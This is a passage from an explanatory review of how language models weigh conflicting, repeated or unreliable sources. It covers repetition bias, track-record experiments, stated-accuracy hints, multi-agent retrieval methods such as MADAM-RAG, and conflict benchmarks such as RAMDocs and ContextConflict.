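The simplest remedy is to instruct the model. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer, adding that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most models it did not restore the original ranking of sources. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, the largest Llama model in the test.

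They also retrained one of the smallest models, Gemma 3 4B. An unchanged copy of the model, the teacher, answered prompts in which each table appeared once. The version in training, the student, had to match those answers whether or not one of the tables appeared twice. Training minimised

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, once; student, once) + 0.8 × D(teacher, once; student, repeated)

where D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The term with weight 0.2 preserves the model's existing preferences among sources, and the term with weight 0.8 penalises any change caused by repetition. The training examples used newspapers and named people, while the final test used government agencies and social media users.

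The table gives the results of combining this training with an instruction to consider credibility. All figures are percentage points.

| Conflict | Preference for government, before → after | Effect of repetition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 29.6 → 21.5 | 45.9 → 9.55 |
| Government against social media | 3.4 → 9.1 | 33.2 → 7.2 |

The effect of repetition fell by up to 79.2%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preference. The effect is now smaller than the preference for government in both rows, so on average a repeated table should no longer reverse the choice. The second row also shows that the original ranking was weak in this model, with a preference of only 3.4 points, so it would not have taken much pressure of any kind to reverse it.

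The training also made the model respond to two users with separate tables more as it does to two users named over one table, which may be a drawback. This is right if one user copied the other, but if both had checked the registry's files themselves, the model would probably give their agreement too little weight. Removing duplicate tables before the model reads them would have solved the problem in this experiment, but Schuster and colleagues point out that real documents are harder to deduplicate and that doing so without regard to their sources would be inappropriate.

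Shao and colleagues tested a similar rule by giving models six reports from two sources and telling them to count only the earliest report from each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly. When the reports from a source were independent, this raised the average squared error of their probabilities by 0.044, from almost zero. When the reports were exact repeats, the same instruction reduced the error of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, from 0.031 to 0.001. Telling models to ignore repetition therefore helps those that overcount copies, but can make models that already count correctly less accurate.

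### Newer models

The 13 models in the social media test date from 2024 and early 2025, and they had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. Reasoning might have helped, though there is little evidence on this. Naphade found that asking models to reason step by step changed their probabilities by less than half a percentage point, but the models were asked to do so only after they had answered.

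Shao and colleagues tested two of the same models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, alongside much newer ones. They specified in the prompts how accurate each report was, which reports shared a source and how strongly those reports depended on each other. When three reports from one source were bound to agree, together they were worth exactly one report. Qwen weighted them as about 3.4 reports and Gemma as about 5.5, both more than three independent reports would be worth. Claude Haiku 5.5, without extended reasoning, weighted them as 2.9.

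Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which could reason before answering, counted copied reports as one. Across all levels of dependence, each model's probability was within 0.001 of the exact answer in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. The strongest models can evidently discount copies correctly when they know how the reports are related.

In a smaller exploratory test, Shao and colleagues also replaced the exact figures for dependence with a verbal description. The two models then matched the exact answer in only 32% and 44% of cases, which is unsurprising because they lacked the numbers needed to calculate it. The models still discounted agreeing reports more when the reports were described as more dependent. Both versions of the prompt identified which reports shared a source, which a model reading ordinary web pages would have to work out for itself.

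## Witnesses whose track records are known

In the social media test, models had to guess how accurate a registry or an unknown user might be. Other contexts record how often each source has been right. Suppose a warehouse regularly checks its two scanners. The first gave the correct shelf in seven of its last eight checks, and the second in four of eight. The first now reports that a parcel is on shelf A, and the second reports that it is on shelf B.

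### What a track record is worth

Assume that the parcel is on one of the two shelves, that each is equally likely before anyone reads the scanners, and that the scanners' errors are independent. If the parcel is on A, the first scanner is right and the second is wrong, which has a probability of 7/8 × 4/8 = 28/64. If the parcel is on B, the first is wrong and the second is right, which has a probability of 1/8 × 4/8 = 4/64. The reports are seven times as likely if the parcel is on A, so the odds of A are 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5%.

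A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a report if its claim is true, divided by the probability of the same report if the claim is false. With two possible answers and a source that is right with probability r, it equals r / (1 − r), the factor that weighed the registry against the users. The first scanner's ratio is (7/8) / (1/8) = 7. The second scanner's is 1, because it is wrong as often as it is right, so its report is worth no more than a coin toss. In general,

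odds of A = prior odds of A × [r₁ / (1 − r₁)] / [r₂ / (1 − r₂)]

where r₁ is the accuracy of the source for A and r₂ is the accuracy of the source for B.

If the first scanner had been right in all eight checks, the formula would make A certain, but eight checks are too few to justify certainty. A common remedy is *smoothing*, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. This is the (k + 1) / (n + 2) rule from the coin example. It lowers the first scanner's estimated accuracy from 7/8 to 8/10 and leaves the second's at one half, so the odds of A fall to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

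| Record of the source for A | Record of the source for B | Chance of A, raw | Chance of A, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 87.5% | 80% |
| 70 of 80 | 40 of 80 | 87.5% | 87% |
| 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 100% | 90% |
| 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 70% | 63% |
| 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 62.5% | 60% |

The first two rows show that the length of a record matters as well as the success rate. Language models often handle length badly, at least with coins. Li and colleagues showed nine open-weight models the results of 64 tosses, then added new tosses to measure how much weight the models gave the old ones. The models treated the 64 old tosses as if there were 20 to 53 of them when the prompt listed them one by one, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. When three of the models reasoned before answering and wrote out the counts, they treated the old tosses as 58 to 67, close to the correct 64.

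### Exchanging the track records

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one, the question is whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet at 14:00. The context includes a trusted record of where the binder was at 10:00, later observations from two sources that disagree, and eight earlier cases for each source in which someone verified its report. One source was right in seven cases and the other in four. The effect of exchanging these histories is

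shift = P(chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(chooses B | A's source has the better record)

A model that always follows the better source shifts by 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the histories shifts by 0.

In the 300 most closely matched scenarios, Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time when asked separately, but its choices shifted by 0.0 points. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time, and its choices shifted by 100 points. The table gives these results and the responses to three other features.

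| Model | Identifies the better source | Exchange of histories | Separate observations | Time of the event | Order of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 20.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 58.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 75.0 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 27.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 35.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
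| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 42.3 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B's 99.5% overstates how well it understood the histories. In a follow-up test, it gave both sources' exact scores in only 36% of cases, and when the two records were equal, it almost never recognised this. GPT-5.4's results are better evidence of a recognition–use gap. It gave the right score for a single source 95% of the time and always identified the better one, yet its choices shifted by only 6.3 points. The same gap appears when models weigh clinical trials.

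A small shift can be reasonable, because the trusted record from 10:00 may make one answer more likely from the start. Binders don't move often. If the odds that this one stayed put are better than 7 to 1, a careful reader would give the same answer whichever source had the better history. Each later observation in this test is also imperfect, because part of the binder's label is missing. Zhang and colleagues therefore set no correct answer for these questions. This defence is weaker for Qwen3.5-27B, because reordering the text alone changed its choices by 43.7 points in another part of the test.

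The models also ran under different settings, with reasoning switched off for the Qwen models and the providers' usual settings for the commercial ones. All had to reply with just a letter. Reasoning before answering may therefore explain some of the gap between 0 and 100.

### Lineage, time and order

The column for separate observations shows the effect of lineage. It compares two messengers who pass on the same observation of the binder's position with two who each pass on a different one. The effect was largest for GPT-5.4, at 75 points. For Qwen3.5-27B, a separate observation added 58.7 points, compared with 5.7 for a second messenger with the same observation and 2.0 for one messenger repeating it. Qwen3.5-27B was far less sensitive to repetition here than the older models were in the social media test, perhaps because these scenarios label the origin of each report.

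GPT-6 Sol looks close to ideal in most columns, but oddly, it chose the reported answer 23 points less often when one messenger gave the same report twice. Its sensitivity to lineage depended on the design. In another set of conditions, where both sources had good records or both had poor ones, separate observations changed its choices by only 0.7 points. The quality of the records changed them by 94.3 points, which left almost no room for lineage to affect them.

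To test the effect of time, the researchers varied whether a report described 08:00 or 12:00. This should matter a great deal, because the trusted record is from 10:00 and a report about 08:00 can't show that the binder moved afterwards. The change shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 99.8 points but Claude Opus 4.7's by only 25.3. Paragraph order should make no difference, since it doesn't change any of the times. Negative figures in the last column mean that a model favoured text that came later in the prompt. InternVL3.5-14B, a smaller model, favoured earlier text by 39.4 points.

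When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record of the position at 14:00, every model in the table answered correctly at least 96% of the time. The models could follow the scenarios, and they differed only when they had to weigh the evidence without such a record.

### Restating the facts and adding a rule

The researchers then tried to strengthen the effect of the histories in three Qwen models by restating the facts already in the context, including each source's score, just before the question. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's shift from 1.0 to 25.6 points and Qwen3.6-27B's from 4.6 to 13.6. Irrelevant text of similar length did not raise the shift, so the restated facts were responsible. Organising the facts into a ledger made little further difference.

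A larger gain came from a rule telling the models to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened. With both the ledger and the rule, the shifts reached 64.4 and 65.0 points. The rule did not name an answer or specify how much weight to give each feature. These two models could evidently use the histories but did not do so unprompted.

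The remedy did not work for every model. Qwen3.5-9B never shifted by more than 0.6 points, although the rule made it more sensitive to lineage. In a separate test, adding the exact scores left Qwen3.8-27B at 0.0. The rule also had a drawback in Qwen3.5-27B, where it reduced the effect of event time by 11.8 points. Irrelevant text alone reduced the effect of paragraph order in that model from 41.8 to 16.0 points, so part of that bias seems to come from how close a paragraph is to the question.

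*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) also separates misjudging a source from failing to act on the judgment. The models' updates had a correlation of only 0.03 with the sources' reliability and 0.07 with the sources' popularity. When the models rated each source before updating, their updates had a correlation of 0.089 with actual reliability and 0.46 with their own ratings. This suggests that misjudgment is a large part of the problem. However, the models had just produced those ratings, which may have increased the ratings' influence, as restating the facts did. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at using reliability.

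### Whether a complete switch is an overreaction

The evidence in the scanner example supports A at 87.5%, or 80% after smoothing, so a shift of 100 points might seem excessive. It is the right response when a model has to choose one answer. Always choosing the likelier shelf is correct 87.5% of the time. A model that chose A in 87.5% of cases, to match its confidence, would be correct only

0.875² + 0.125² = 0.781

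or 78.1% of the time, and exchanging the histories would shift its choices by 75 points. Grok 4.3's shift of 73 points is close to this, but it doesn't show that Grok matches probabilities. The model could have switched completely in some scenarios and ignored the histories in others.

Reporting A as certain would be an overreaction. Someone acting on the answer may need to know about the one-in-eight chance of error. If wrongly going to shelf A were more than seven times as bad as wrongly going to shelf B, B would be the better choice even though A is more likely. A forced choice can't show whether GPT-6 Sol's confidence was reasonable, because a model should switch completely to A whether the probability of A is 60% or 99%.

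Confidence ratings are more informative here. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a 20-week log of two villagers' forecasts of whether a river would be high or low. One villager was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a new forecast was to be right when each villager made it. If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, the rating should be 90 for the better forecaster and 50 for the other, a difference of 40 points. Smoothing reduces the expected difference to about 36. The models' ratings differed by 15.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 19.3 for GPT-5, about 29 for DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, 37.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 41.1 for Qwen3.5-27B. Four of the six models gave the better record too little weight, and none gave it far too much.

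Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by just 0.7 points in the binder scenarios. Guan's prompts allowed brief reasoning before the rating and contained no rival report or earlier trusted record. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the near-zero shift, but it was clearly not a fixed inability to use track records.

### Hints from a source of stated accuracy

A prompt can also state how accurate a source is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) added such a source to four-option multiple-choice exam questions. In this context–memory conflict, the prompt described a predictor that is correct with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, then named the predictor's pick.

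With four options, the likelihood ratio changes. If the named option is correct, the predictor names it with probability r. If it is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − r) / 3. Dividing the first by the second gives 3r / (1 − r), and taking the natural logarithm gives the ideal change in *log-odds*, which are log(p / (1 − p)) for an answer with probability p:

ideal shift = log(3r / (1 − r))

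At r = 25% the predictor is no better than chance, so the shift should be log(1) = 0. Below 25% the shift should be negative, because a predictor that does worse than chance gives a reason to avoid whatever it names.

| Stated accuracy | Ideal shift | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
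| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

Both models moved strongly towards a hint from a predictor with chance accuracy, which carries no information. Gemma's shift of 1.59 would be right for a predictor with 62% accuracy, and Qwen's shift of 2.70 for one with 83%. Qwen's shift at 95% accuracy is almost exactly right, but probably by coincidence, since the model moved more than half as far for a predictor that is nearly always wrong. Even at a stated accuracy of 0%, which rules out the named option, Qwen chose that option 79% of the time, up from 49% without a hint.

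The models could move away from an option when told to. When the prompt said a professor thought the answer was *not* a given option, that option's log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A hint from a malicious actor trying to mislead the model still slightly raised the suggested option's log-odds, by about 0.44 in both models, and in some of the written reasoning they treated that hint as an instruction. The models apparently responded much more to the direction of a suggestion than to its value as evidence.

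These are very small models, and larger ones may do better. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models wrong suggestions from a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. A Gemma model followed 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of them, respectively, and a Claude model followed 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3%. Both were much more cautious when the stated accuracy was 20% or 50% than when it was 90%. The figures for the 90% source do not show excessive trust, because following such a source can be reasonable even when its suggestion turns out to be wrong.

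Whether it helps to consult a source depends partly on how good the model is without it. Kawada and Kellis work out the accuracy a source needs before it is worth consulting. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly alone, 95% after a correct suggestion and 40% after a wrong one. Consulting a source with accuracy r gives 0.95r + 0.40(1 − r), which exceeds 0.80 only if

r > (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 0.73

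A weaker model with corresponding figures of 40%, 90% and 15% gains from any source that is right more than a third of the time. A source with 60% accuracy would help the weaker model and harm the stronger one, so no rule based only on the source can be best for both.

Prompts often don't state how accurate a source is. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, presented the same new information either as something the reader had learned or as something that "someone said". For example, a wet street suggests rain, but less strongly after news of a water-splashing festival nearby. Information presented as learned shifted the models' probabilities by 16 to 29 points on average in the expected direction. Attributing it to someone reduced the shift by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of 15 set-ups. Some reduction is sensible, but in several set-ups the attribution also made the probability move the wrong way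 more often. That is harder to justify unless the speaker is wrong more often than right.

### Recency against reliability

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, the time of an event affected the Qwen models and GPT-5.4 much more than a source's history did. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in seven open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The models had to predict whether the next risk reading would be high or low, given a series of 16 readings and a written summary that supported the opposite prediction. In one test, the readings and the summary covered different periods, and the newer source was right. In another, they covered the same period, but one was visibly unreliable: either half its readings were missing or a note said that the underlying observations were incomplete or corrupted.

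The models followed the newer source more consistently than the reliable one. Accuracy was generally higher when the correct source came last in the prompt, as with the Qwen models in the binder scenarios. However, neither cue was a track record of right and wrong reports, and the two may not have been equally strong. A series missing eight of its 16 readings can still show a clear trend, so a model has some reason to rely on it, whereas an old reading is a poor guide to the next minute if newer ones contradict it.

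The models did worst when the prompt included an outside forecast that contradicted the observations. They were told that a forecasting tool had analysed the same observations. The tool had no extra information, so its forecast should have added little. When the forecast came after the observations, the Qwen3 and Gemma models often had close to zero accuracy. Llama and Mistral were much less affected, although they were worse at reading the numbers to begin with.

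Not all models prefer recency to reliability. In the binder scenarios, swapping the witnesses' track records affected Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 more than changing the time did, and GPT-6 Sol responded almost completely to both changes.

### What the record is about

A track record measures accuracy on a particular kind of question. The scanner that finds shelves reliably may be useless for weighing parcels, in which case its likelihood ratio for weights would be 1. The preference for a medical journal on health research but not on computer vision reflects the same distinction.

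Guan tested how far the river forecasters' track records carried over to explanations of village events. In each case, either the better or the worse forecaster endorsed a natural or a spiritual explanation. For instance, the forecaster attributed a recurring fever either to conditions in the goat pens or to the spirits of a burial ground. The table gives the difference in ratings between the two forecasters. In the last column, the models answered as lifelong residents of a village where people believe spirits exist.

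| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Spiritual causes, as a resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

Five models applied a witness's track record to natural causes but hardly at all to spiritual ones. This may be because they rated spiritual causes close to zero whoever endorsed them, which left little room for a difference. When they answered as residents, they rated the same explanations 26 to 63 before anyone endorsed them. But the record still added little in most models, which suggests that they treated it as irrelevant to spirits. The exception was Qwen3.5-27B, where the record's effect on ratings of spiritual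 causes rose to match its effect on ratings of natural ones.

It is less clear that the record should carry over to goat pens, because predicting a river's level requires different knowledge from diagnosing a fever. A difference of 20 or 30 points is large for such indirect evidence. Llama's answers may be closer to right here, but they also didn't reflect the record on other facts about the same river, where some carry-over would be reasonable.

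How the forecasters explained their methods also mattered. When the more accurate forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a marked measuring post, its advantage on natural causes shrank by about 5 to 18 points in every model, even though the log of correct forecasts was the same. For Haiku and Qwen, crediting an "intuitive sense of the river" reduced the advantage at least as much. Those two models may have been discounting any method that nobody could check, whether or not it involved spirits.

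Another of Guan's experiments gave the speakers a role but no track record. Models rated obscure New Age statements from a scientist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study across 24 countries had found such statements more credible from a scientist. The models favoured the spiritual leader in ten of twelve comparisons and rated the two speakers equally in the other two. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, keeping them equally meaningless, the models favoured the scientist in ten of the twelve comparisons, mostly because they rated the spiritual leader lower. The experiment used only two statements of each type, so it can't show how general the reversal is, but the models' ratings depended on whether the speaker suited the subject.

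## Documents that disagree for different reasons

A source's track record helps when two documents describe the same thing, but documents can also appear to disagree because they describe different things. A search for Michael Jordan's date of birth might return one page that gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another that gives 1956, for a professor with the same name. Both are right, but a third page that gives 1998 for the basketball player is wrong. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* to show that a single reply may have to treat two conflicts differently. The reply should give both 1963 and 1956, explain which person each year belongs to, and leave out 1998.

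Averaging the three years gives 1972, a year in which neither man was born. Choosing the date that appears on the most pages would leave out the professor as soon as a second page about the player turned up. A model can tell the two true dates apart by each man's occupation, which the pages mention.

### Namesakes, falsehoods and noise in one search

Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 such questions. Each question has one to three valid answers, and one to three documents support each answer, so some valid answers have much more support than others. For each question, they also added up to two false documents and up to two irrelevant or low-quality ones. On average, a question has 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer.

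The false documents in RAMDocs are retrieved pages in which a plausible wrong answer replaces the right one. If a page said Michael Jordan was born in 1998, a reader could reject it if it also said he won a championship in 1991, but a short passage may contain no such clue. The model then has to rely on its memory or count how many documents support each answer. For some of the false documents, there is probably nothing in the context that shows they are false.

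The procedure they propose, MADAM-RAG, uses several copies of one model, called agents. Each agent answers the question from a single document. Another copy, the aggregator, reads these answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation. In the next round, each agent reads the aggregator's text and either keeps or revises its own answer:

answer of agent i in round t = model(question, document i, combined answer and explanation from round t − 1)

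The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. In the Jordan example, the two agents with true pages keep their dates because they identify the pages as being about different men, while the agent with the false page cannot defend 1998. This differs from debates among models that start with their own opinions, because each agent here starts with only a document.

The table gives the 2025 results on RAMDocs as percentages. A reply counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false ones.

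| Model | No documents | All documents in one prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2 | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.5 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

Astute RAG, an earlier method, groups consistent information from the documents and the model's own knowledge, then answers from the most reliable group. This is a sensible way to exclude falsehoods, but it can also exclude accurate documents about a professor who shares a name with someone else.

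MADAM-RAG's advantage over a single prompt was only 1.8 points for Llama, or nine questions out of 500, which could be chance. The gains were larger on datasets with one kind of conflict, at 4.0 to 11.5 points on AmbigDocs, which has only namesakes, and 15.8 to 19.2 points on a part of FaithEval where documents contradict each other and one answer is right. For Llama, the second and third rounds of debate added 5.3 of the 15.8 points on FaithEval. Most of the benefit seems to come from reading the documents separately and then combining the answers, rather than from the debate.

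Reading each document separately also reduced the effect of how many documents supported an answer. In a test with two valid answers and no false documents, Wang and colleagues kept one document for the first answer and increased the number for the second from one to three. Accuracy with a single prompt fell by up to 8%, because the model increasingly left out the less common answer. MADAM-RAG's accuracy fell less. When they instead added one to three documents supporting the same false answer, accuracy fell by 46% for both the single prompt and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but remained higher than theirs.

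The procedure depends on each agent extracting the right claim from its document. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts it to conflicts between Chinese and English documents. The adapted version beat single-prompt methods on test items written from templates, but a simple set of rules got all of those items right. When the researchers rewrote the text to sound natural, the adapted version did worse than a single prompt.

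### What each cause calls for

The Jordan pages disagree for two reasons. Cattan and colleagues distinguish five situations in their benchmark, CONFLICTS, and specify the reply they expect in each.

| Situation | Example | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The *Titanic* sailed on 10 April 1912, or in April 1912 | Answer directly, without hedging |
| Complementary information | Whether public transport is faster than driving, which depends on the city | Combine the answers without presenting them as a debate |
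| Conflicting opinions or research | Whether fasting is good for people with diabetes | Summarise the positions neutrally |
| Outdated information | Whether 35, 37 or 38 countries recognise same-sex marriage | Give the newest figure, with older ones optional |
| Misinformation | Whether season 5 of *Prison Break* came out on 4 April or 30 May 2017 | Give the correct date and ignore the false source |

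In another search result, the season of *Prison Break* starts on 4 April and ends on 30 May, so the false source has apparently given the date of the last episode. A model can explain this mistake by comparing the two pages, without knowing anything about the programme.

The benchmark has 458 queries with about nine Google results each, which expert annotators sorted by hand. The annotators found only five cases of misinformation. Cattan and colleagues suggest this is because search engines demote misleading pages. They chose queries likely to produce conflicts, so the proportions do not describe ordinary searches. Still, RAMDocs probably contains far more false information than a typical results page.

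When a question had one correct answer, the six model set-ups in the test included it in 87 to 92% of their replies, but only 59 to 68% of all replies took the expected form. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, did worst on conflicting opinions, where 36.2% of its replies took that form, compared with 74 to 83% in the other categories. On these questions, it tended to give only one viewpoint or lean heavily towards one. When the sources agreed, or some were out of date, it often hedged unnecessarily.

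A general instruction to present all sides would fix some errors and cause others, because the errors run in opposite directions. Telling models the true type of conflict raised the share of suitable replies by 24 percentage points on average. When the models had to identify the type themselves, the gain was 9 points. Having Gemini identify the type doubled its share of suitable replies on conflicting opinions to 73.3%, but lowered it from 78.4% to 74.7% where there was no conflict.

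Newer models are only somewhat better at naming the cause. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, found that Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the type of conflict for 70.0% of 406 queries from the benchmark, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also took queries that had no conflict and altered one source to give a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised this as misinformation in 52.1% of cases.

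Removing every publication date barely affected its accuracy. Khatri and colleagues infer that models identify outdated pages from their content, such as the words "former" or "as of". That often works, but it would fail on the hotel's copy of last year's bus timetable unless the page mentioned the year.

Khatri and colleagues also repeated the test of whether telling a model the type of conflict improves its replies. The model also received a description of the expected reply, so some of any gain comes from following instructions rather than from understanding the conflict. Giving the model the correct type improved its replies according to both of the models that graded them. When the type was instead one that Gemini 2.5 Flash had predicted, the share of suitable replies rose from 87.9 to 91.6% according to one grader but fell from 91.1 to 89.7% according to the other, a drop that could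 be due to chance.

### Six types in ContextConflict

Few benchmarks have enough examples of each cause to compare them. ContextConflict, the dataset of Yang and colleagues, has 5,781 samples divided among six types, with 787 to 1,020 in each. Three types have a single right answer:

- *Misinformation*: some of the evidence is false.
- *Temporal*: each document was true at some time.
- *Inferential*: the conflict appears only when the reader reasons from several statements together.

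The other three call for a summary that covers everything:

- *Ambiguity*: the documents describe namesakes.
- *Granularity*: the answers are compatible but differ in detail, such as a broad diagnosis and a specific infection that falls under it.
- *Perspective*: the documents take incompatible positions on the same question.

One temporal question is which university a researcher called Alvaro Mata attended in 2030. According to one document, he was at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. According to another, dated December 2038, he had been at Macquarie University for 14 years, so he started there in 2024 and was there in 2030. A model that simply followed the newest document would give the same answer.

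For summaries, Yang and colleagues measure how evenly a reply draws on the documents. A small language model calculates how likely the reply's wording is given different combinations of documents, and each document's share is the average increase in likelihood from adding it. The imbalance score is 0 when all the shares are equal and 100 when one document has a 100% share. With two or three documents, the score is the largest share minus the smallest, so shares of 60, 30 and 10% give a score of 50.

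The first three columns below show accuracy, where higher is better. The last three show imbalance, where lower is better.

| Model | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal | Ambiguity | Granularity | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 26.1 | 20.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.3 | 54.6 | 61.9 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4 | 38.6 | 65.7 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 33.9 |
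| gpt-oss-120b | 44.1 | 51.4 | 64.5 | 31.9 | 23.8 | 31.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.7 | 51.8 | 63.2 | 39.8 | 21.8 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.4 | 46.0 | 49.7 | 27.7 | 30.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 27.5 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 34.4 | 36.9 |

Temporal conflicts were the easiest of the first three types for most models, and no model reached 50% on inferential ones. The misinformation scores are harder to interpret. One sample sets a real finding that metformin reduces lung scarring in mice against two invented findings, written in the same scientific style, that it does not. Nothing in the context shows which is real, and siding with the majority gives the wrong answer. A low score on such items may only mean that a model relies on the documents it is given. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this description, since the evidence supported 89.9% of its claims on these items, the highest share of any model.

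The imbalance score also has a weakness, because it counts documents rather than positions. If four documents favour longer school days and one opposes them, a summary that gives the two positions equal space draws unevenly on the documents and scores badly. This matters less when the documents differ because of ambiguity, since each one describes a different person.

All seven models drew most heavily on the first piece of evidence. It accounted for 69.0% of Llama 3.1 8B's summary in ambiguity conflicts, where an even share would be about a third. After Yang and colleagues shuffled the documents, whichever came first still accounted for 59.0%, so position explains much of the effect. The Qwen models in the binder scenarios favoured later text, but they were choosing between two answers rather than writing a summary.

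The researchers reduced this bias by changing Llama's internal activity. They recorded the activity as the model read each document alone, then shifted its activity on the full set towards the average of those recordings. Its imbalance on conflicts due to ambiguity fell from 41.5 to 30.8, and its accuracy on temporal conflicts rose from 19.5% to 38.7%. The method requires access to the model's internals.

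They also trained probes to tell conflicting contexts from consistent ones, and the probes worked well for most types of conflict. They take this as a sign that models represent conflicts internally even when they resolve them badly. But they usually made the consistent versions by deleting documents, so a probe could have succeeded partly by detecting a shorter context.

### Whether the reader learns of the conflict

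A reply can draw on every document and still hide the fact that they disagree. *ConflictScore* is an automatic measure of whether a reply acknowledges conflicting evidence. A language model splits the reply into single claims, then labels each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it, or irrelevant to it. Two scores follow, and lower is better for both:

CS-C = claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting document / all claims

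CS-R = average over claims of [contradicting / (supporting + contradicting)]

With the four pages about the Sunday bus, the wrong answer gets a better CS-R than the right one because more pages support it. Both answers have a CS-C of 1. The wrong answer, "the bus runs on Sundays", is a single claim that three pages support and one contradicts, so its CS-R is 1/4. One page supports the right answer, "the bus does not run on Sundays", and three contradict it, so its CS-R is 3/4. The researchers acknowledge that CS-R treats all documents as equally reliable.

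The labelling is accurate. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly determined whether a claim had conflicting evidence in 93.5% of 2,293 test items. The researchers then had three models write short reports from 100 sets of conflicting passages in ConflictingQA. With no special instruction, about half the claims in the reports conflicted with at least one passage (CS-C was 0.51 for GPT-5.4 Mini, 0.53 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 0.54 for Qwen3 32B). Detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims changed these figures to 0.50, 0.51 and 0.56.

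The instructions did not necessarily fail. They encouraged sentences that attribute one figure to one source and a different figure to another. Such a sentence discloses the disagreement, but the software may split it into two claims that each conflict with a passage. CS-C is therefore better at finding contested claims than at judging whether a reply has handled them well.

Telling a model which of its claims are contested can improve its answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this feedback raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% for a prompt that only encouraged attention to the evidence. The feedback sometimes made answers worse. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because more of the documents contradicted it than supported it.

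Assefa and Cho examined the internals of a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model that often gives one answer without mentioning that its sources conflict. They gave it 1,500 questions, each with two documents supporting incompatible answers, and told it to describe any disagreement. It acknowledged the conflict in 35.3% of replies, including 22.4% in which it also declined to choose. In 47% it gave only one side's answer, and most of the remaining replies were cut off. In a separate check without the instruction to describe disagreement, it acknowledged the conflict in 10.9% of replies.

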